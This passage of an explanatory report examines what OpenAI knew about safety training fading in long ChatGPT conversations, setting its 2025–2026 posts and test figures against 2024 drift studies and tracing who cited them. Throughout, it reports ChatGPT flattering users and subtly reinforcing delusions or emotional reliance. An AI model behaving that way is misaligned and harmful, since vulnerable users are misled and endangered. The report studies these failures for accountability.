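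The safety tests that could stop a release dealt mostly with malicious users, although OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health. The warnings in the 2024 drift study were also mostly about malicious users. Lack of knowledge seems to have been only part of the problem, because OpenAI had identified both sycophancy and emotional reliance as risks but had no test for either that could delay a launch. The drift studies could have supplied a method for such a test, but OpenAI would still have had to decide to make releases depend on it. In the second post, OpenAI promised to start treating problems of personality and behaviour as reasons to block a launch. It also said that it hadn't seen as much use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice a year earlier, and that this use hadn't been a primary focus.

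Before OpenAI restored the earlier model, it changed ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce the flattery. The 2024 results on instruction drift suggest that such a change could become somewhat less effective as a conversation gets longer. That mattered little here, because OpenAI began the full withdrawal the next day.

OpenAI addressed long conversations most directly on 26 August 2025, when it wrote that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation gets longer. It prefaced this with "We have learned over time", but gave no date, measurement or study. The company therefore already knew of the weakness, but it isn't clear for how long, or whether it learned of it from experiments, complaints or reports of people in crisis.

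The same statement deals separately with beliefs like those in the delusion cases. OpenAI imagined a user who has gone two nights without sleep and feels invincible enough to drive around the clock. It wrote that ChatGPT might not recognise the danger and "could subtly reinforce it". OpenAI attributed this to its first safeguards having concentrated on acute self-harm, not to the length of the conversation, and said it was working on an update to bring such users back to reality. The statement did describe safeguards that fade in long conversations, but its example was a suicidal user.

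### Tests of long conversations

In October 2025 OpenAI announced an updated GPT-5 and published its first figure for long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reports further gains.

| Date | Test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Long conversations, under suicide and self-harm | Over 95% reliability |
| October 2025 | More than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations | Desired replies rose from 27% to 92% |
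| May 2026 | Long single conversations, suicide and self-harm | Safe responses improved by 50% |
| May 2026 | Long single conversations, harm to others | Safe responses improved by 16% |
| May 2026 | Risk spread over several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | Safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm, 52% for harm to others |

OpenAI based the test behind the 95% figure on real situations and chose conversations in which a model was likely to fail, so the score is more impressive than the same score on ordinary chats. But the accompanying chart covers users who ask for instructions for suicide or self-harm, so it mainly measures whether the model keeps refusing. OpenAI didn't say how many rounds the conversations lasted. It also published no separate figure for long conversations about delusions, although the post includes a sample reply to a frightened, paranoid user after "many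 earlier messages".

The rise from 27% to 92% concerns signs of isolated delusions, psychosis or mania, so it is closer to the cases of 2025. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built this test around cases that its existing models handled badly. The older model scored low partly because of that choice, and its score doesn't mean that it failed in 73% of ordinary conversations. Other evidence also points to a real improvement, though a smaller one. In difficult mental health conversations, clinicians found 39% fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from GPT-4o. Across the company's clinical reviews, experts agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

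OpenAI also said in October that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models, so neither was part of the standard tests during the delusion cases of early 2025.

The May 2026 gains are hard to interpret without the original scores. If "improved by 50%" means that the number of safe responses rose by half, the earlier model responded safely in at most two-thirds of the test conversations, since the new score can't exceed 100%. If OpenAI meant percentage points, the earlier score was at most 50%. If it meant that failures fell by half, the earlier score can't be worked out from the figure. None of these readings contradicts the 95% reported in October, because the newer test used conversations in which earlier messages changed the meaning of a later request.

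In August 2025 OpenAI described long conversations as wearing down a model's training. By May 2026 it was also treating earlier messages as evidence that could reveal a danger. It had begun to store "safety summaries", short notes about worrying earlier chats that ChatGPT can consult for a limited time in rare, serious cases. This approach is consistent with the finding by Nicholls and colleagues that GPT-5.2 became safer when it had more of a troubled user's history to read. The summaries also address a gap in limits on session length, which users can get around by opening a new chat. For now, OpenAI applies the work to suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not to delusions as such.

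### Who cited the drift studies

A public citation would be the simplest evidence that a developer knew of the 2024 studies. There is one such citation across seven documents from 2025 and 2026 in which OpenAI or researchers at Anthropic discuss these problems.

| Date | Document | Outside research named |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Week of 28 April 2025 | OpenAI, first post on sycophancy | None |
| 2 May 2025 | OpenAI, second post on sycophancy | None |
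| 26 August 2025 | OpenAI, statement on people in crisis | None |
| 27 October 2025 | OpenAI, post on sensitive conversations | None |
| 27 October 2025 | OpenAI, addendum to the GPT-5 system card | One paper, on testing jailbreaks |
| January 2026 | Lu and colleagues, *The Assistant Axis* | Many papers, including the drift study by Li and colleagues |
| 14 May 2026 | OpenAI, post on context in conversations | None |

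*The Assistant Axis* has five authors, three of whom worked at Anthropic. Its review of related work briefly discusses the drift study by Li and colleagues. It presents attention decay as the cause of the drift, though Li and colleagues had offered that only as a hypothesis. The citation came almost two years after the drift study and several months after the first reports of delusional spirals, so it can't show that anyone at Anthropic had used the study to prevent such spirals. It also appears in a research paper, not a product description, and Lu and colleagues write that using their own remedy in a real product remains an open challenge.

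The absence of citations from OpenAI's posts is weak evidence that the company didn't know of the research. Companies write such posts for customers and the press, and seldom include references. A post can also link to a study without naming it. The addendum cites only StrongREJECT, the source of a jailbreak test that OpenAI had run. It reports no test of long conversations, where it might have cited a drift study. These documents are also a small part of what developers publish. Other system cards, help pages and posts about users' well-being could cite the drift studies.

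Even researchers, who are expected to cite related work, often leave it out. Li and colleagues don't cite Meta's closely related 2021 study of mistaken identity, although they cite a later paper by Jason Weston, who co-wrote the 2021 study. Robinette and colleagues don't cite Li and colleagues, but that doesn't mean they knew nothing about long conversations.

A developer could also have learned about the problem without reading any of these papers. Microsoft noticed it within a week of releasing a product, and OpenAI had far more long conversations to examine than any university did. Legal caution may also play a part, since OpenAI published its August statement on the day Adam Raine's parents sued it, and a company facing a lawsuit has good reason not to describe exactly what it knew and when.

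Internal records would be much better evidence than reference lists. A 2024 test plan that included conversations of several hundred rounds would show that OpenAI had taken the risk seriously, even if the plan did not mention Li and colleagues. An email warning that safeguards faded in long chats would help establish when the company learned what it says it "learned over time". The lawsuits against OpenAI may eventually make such records public.
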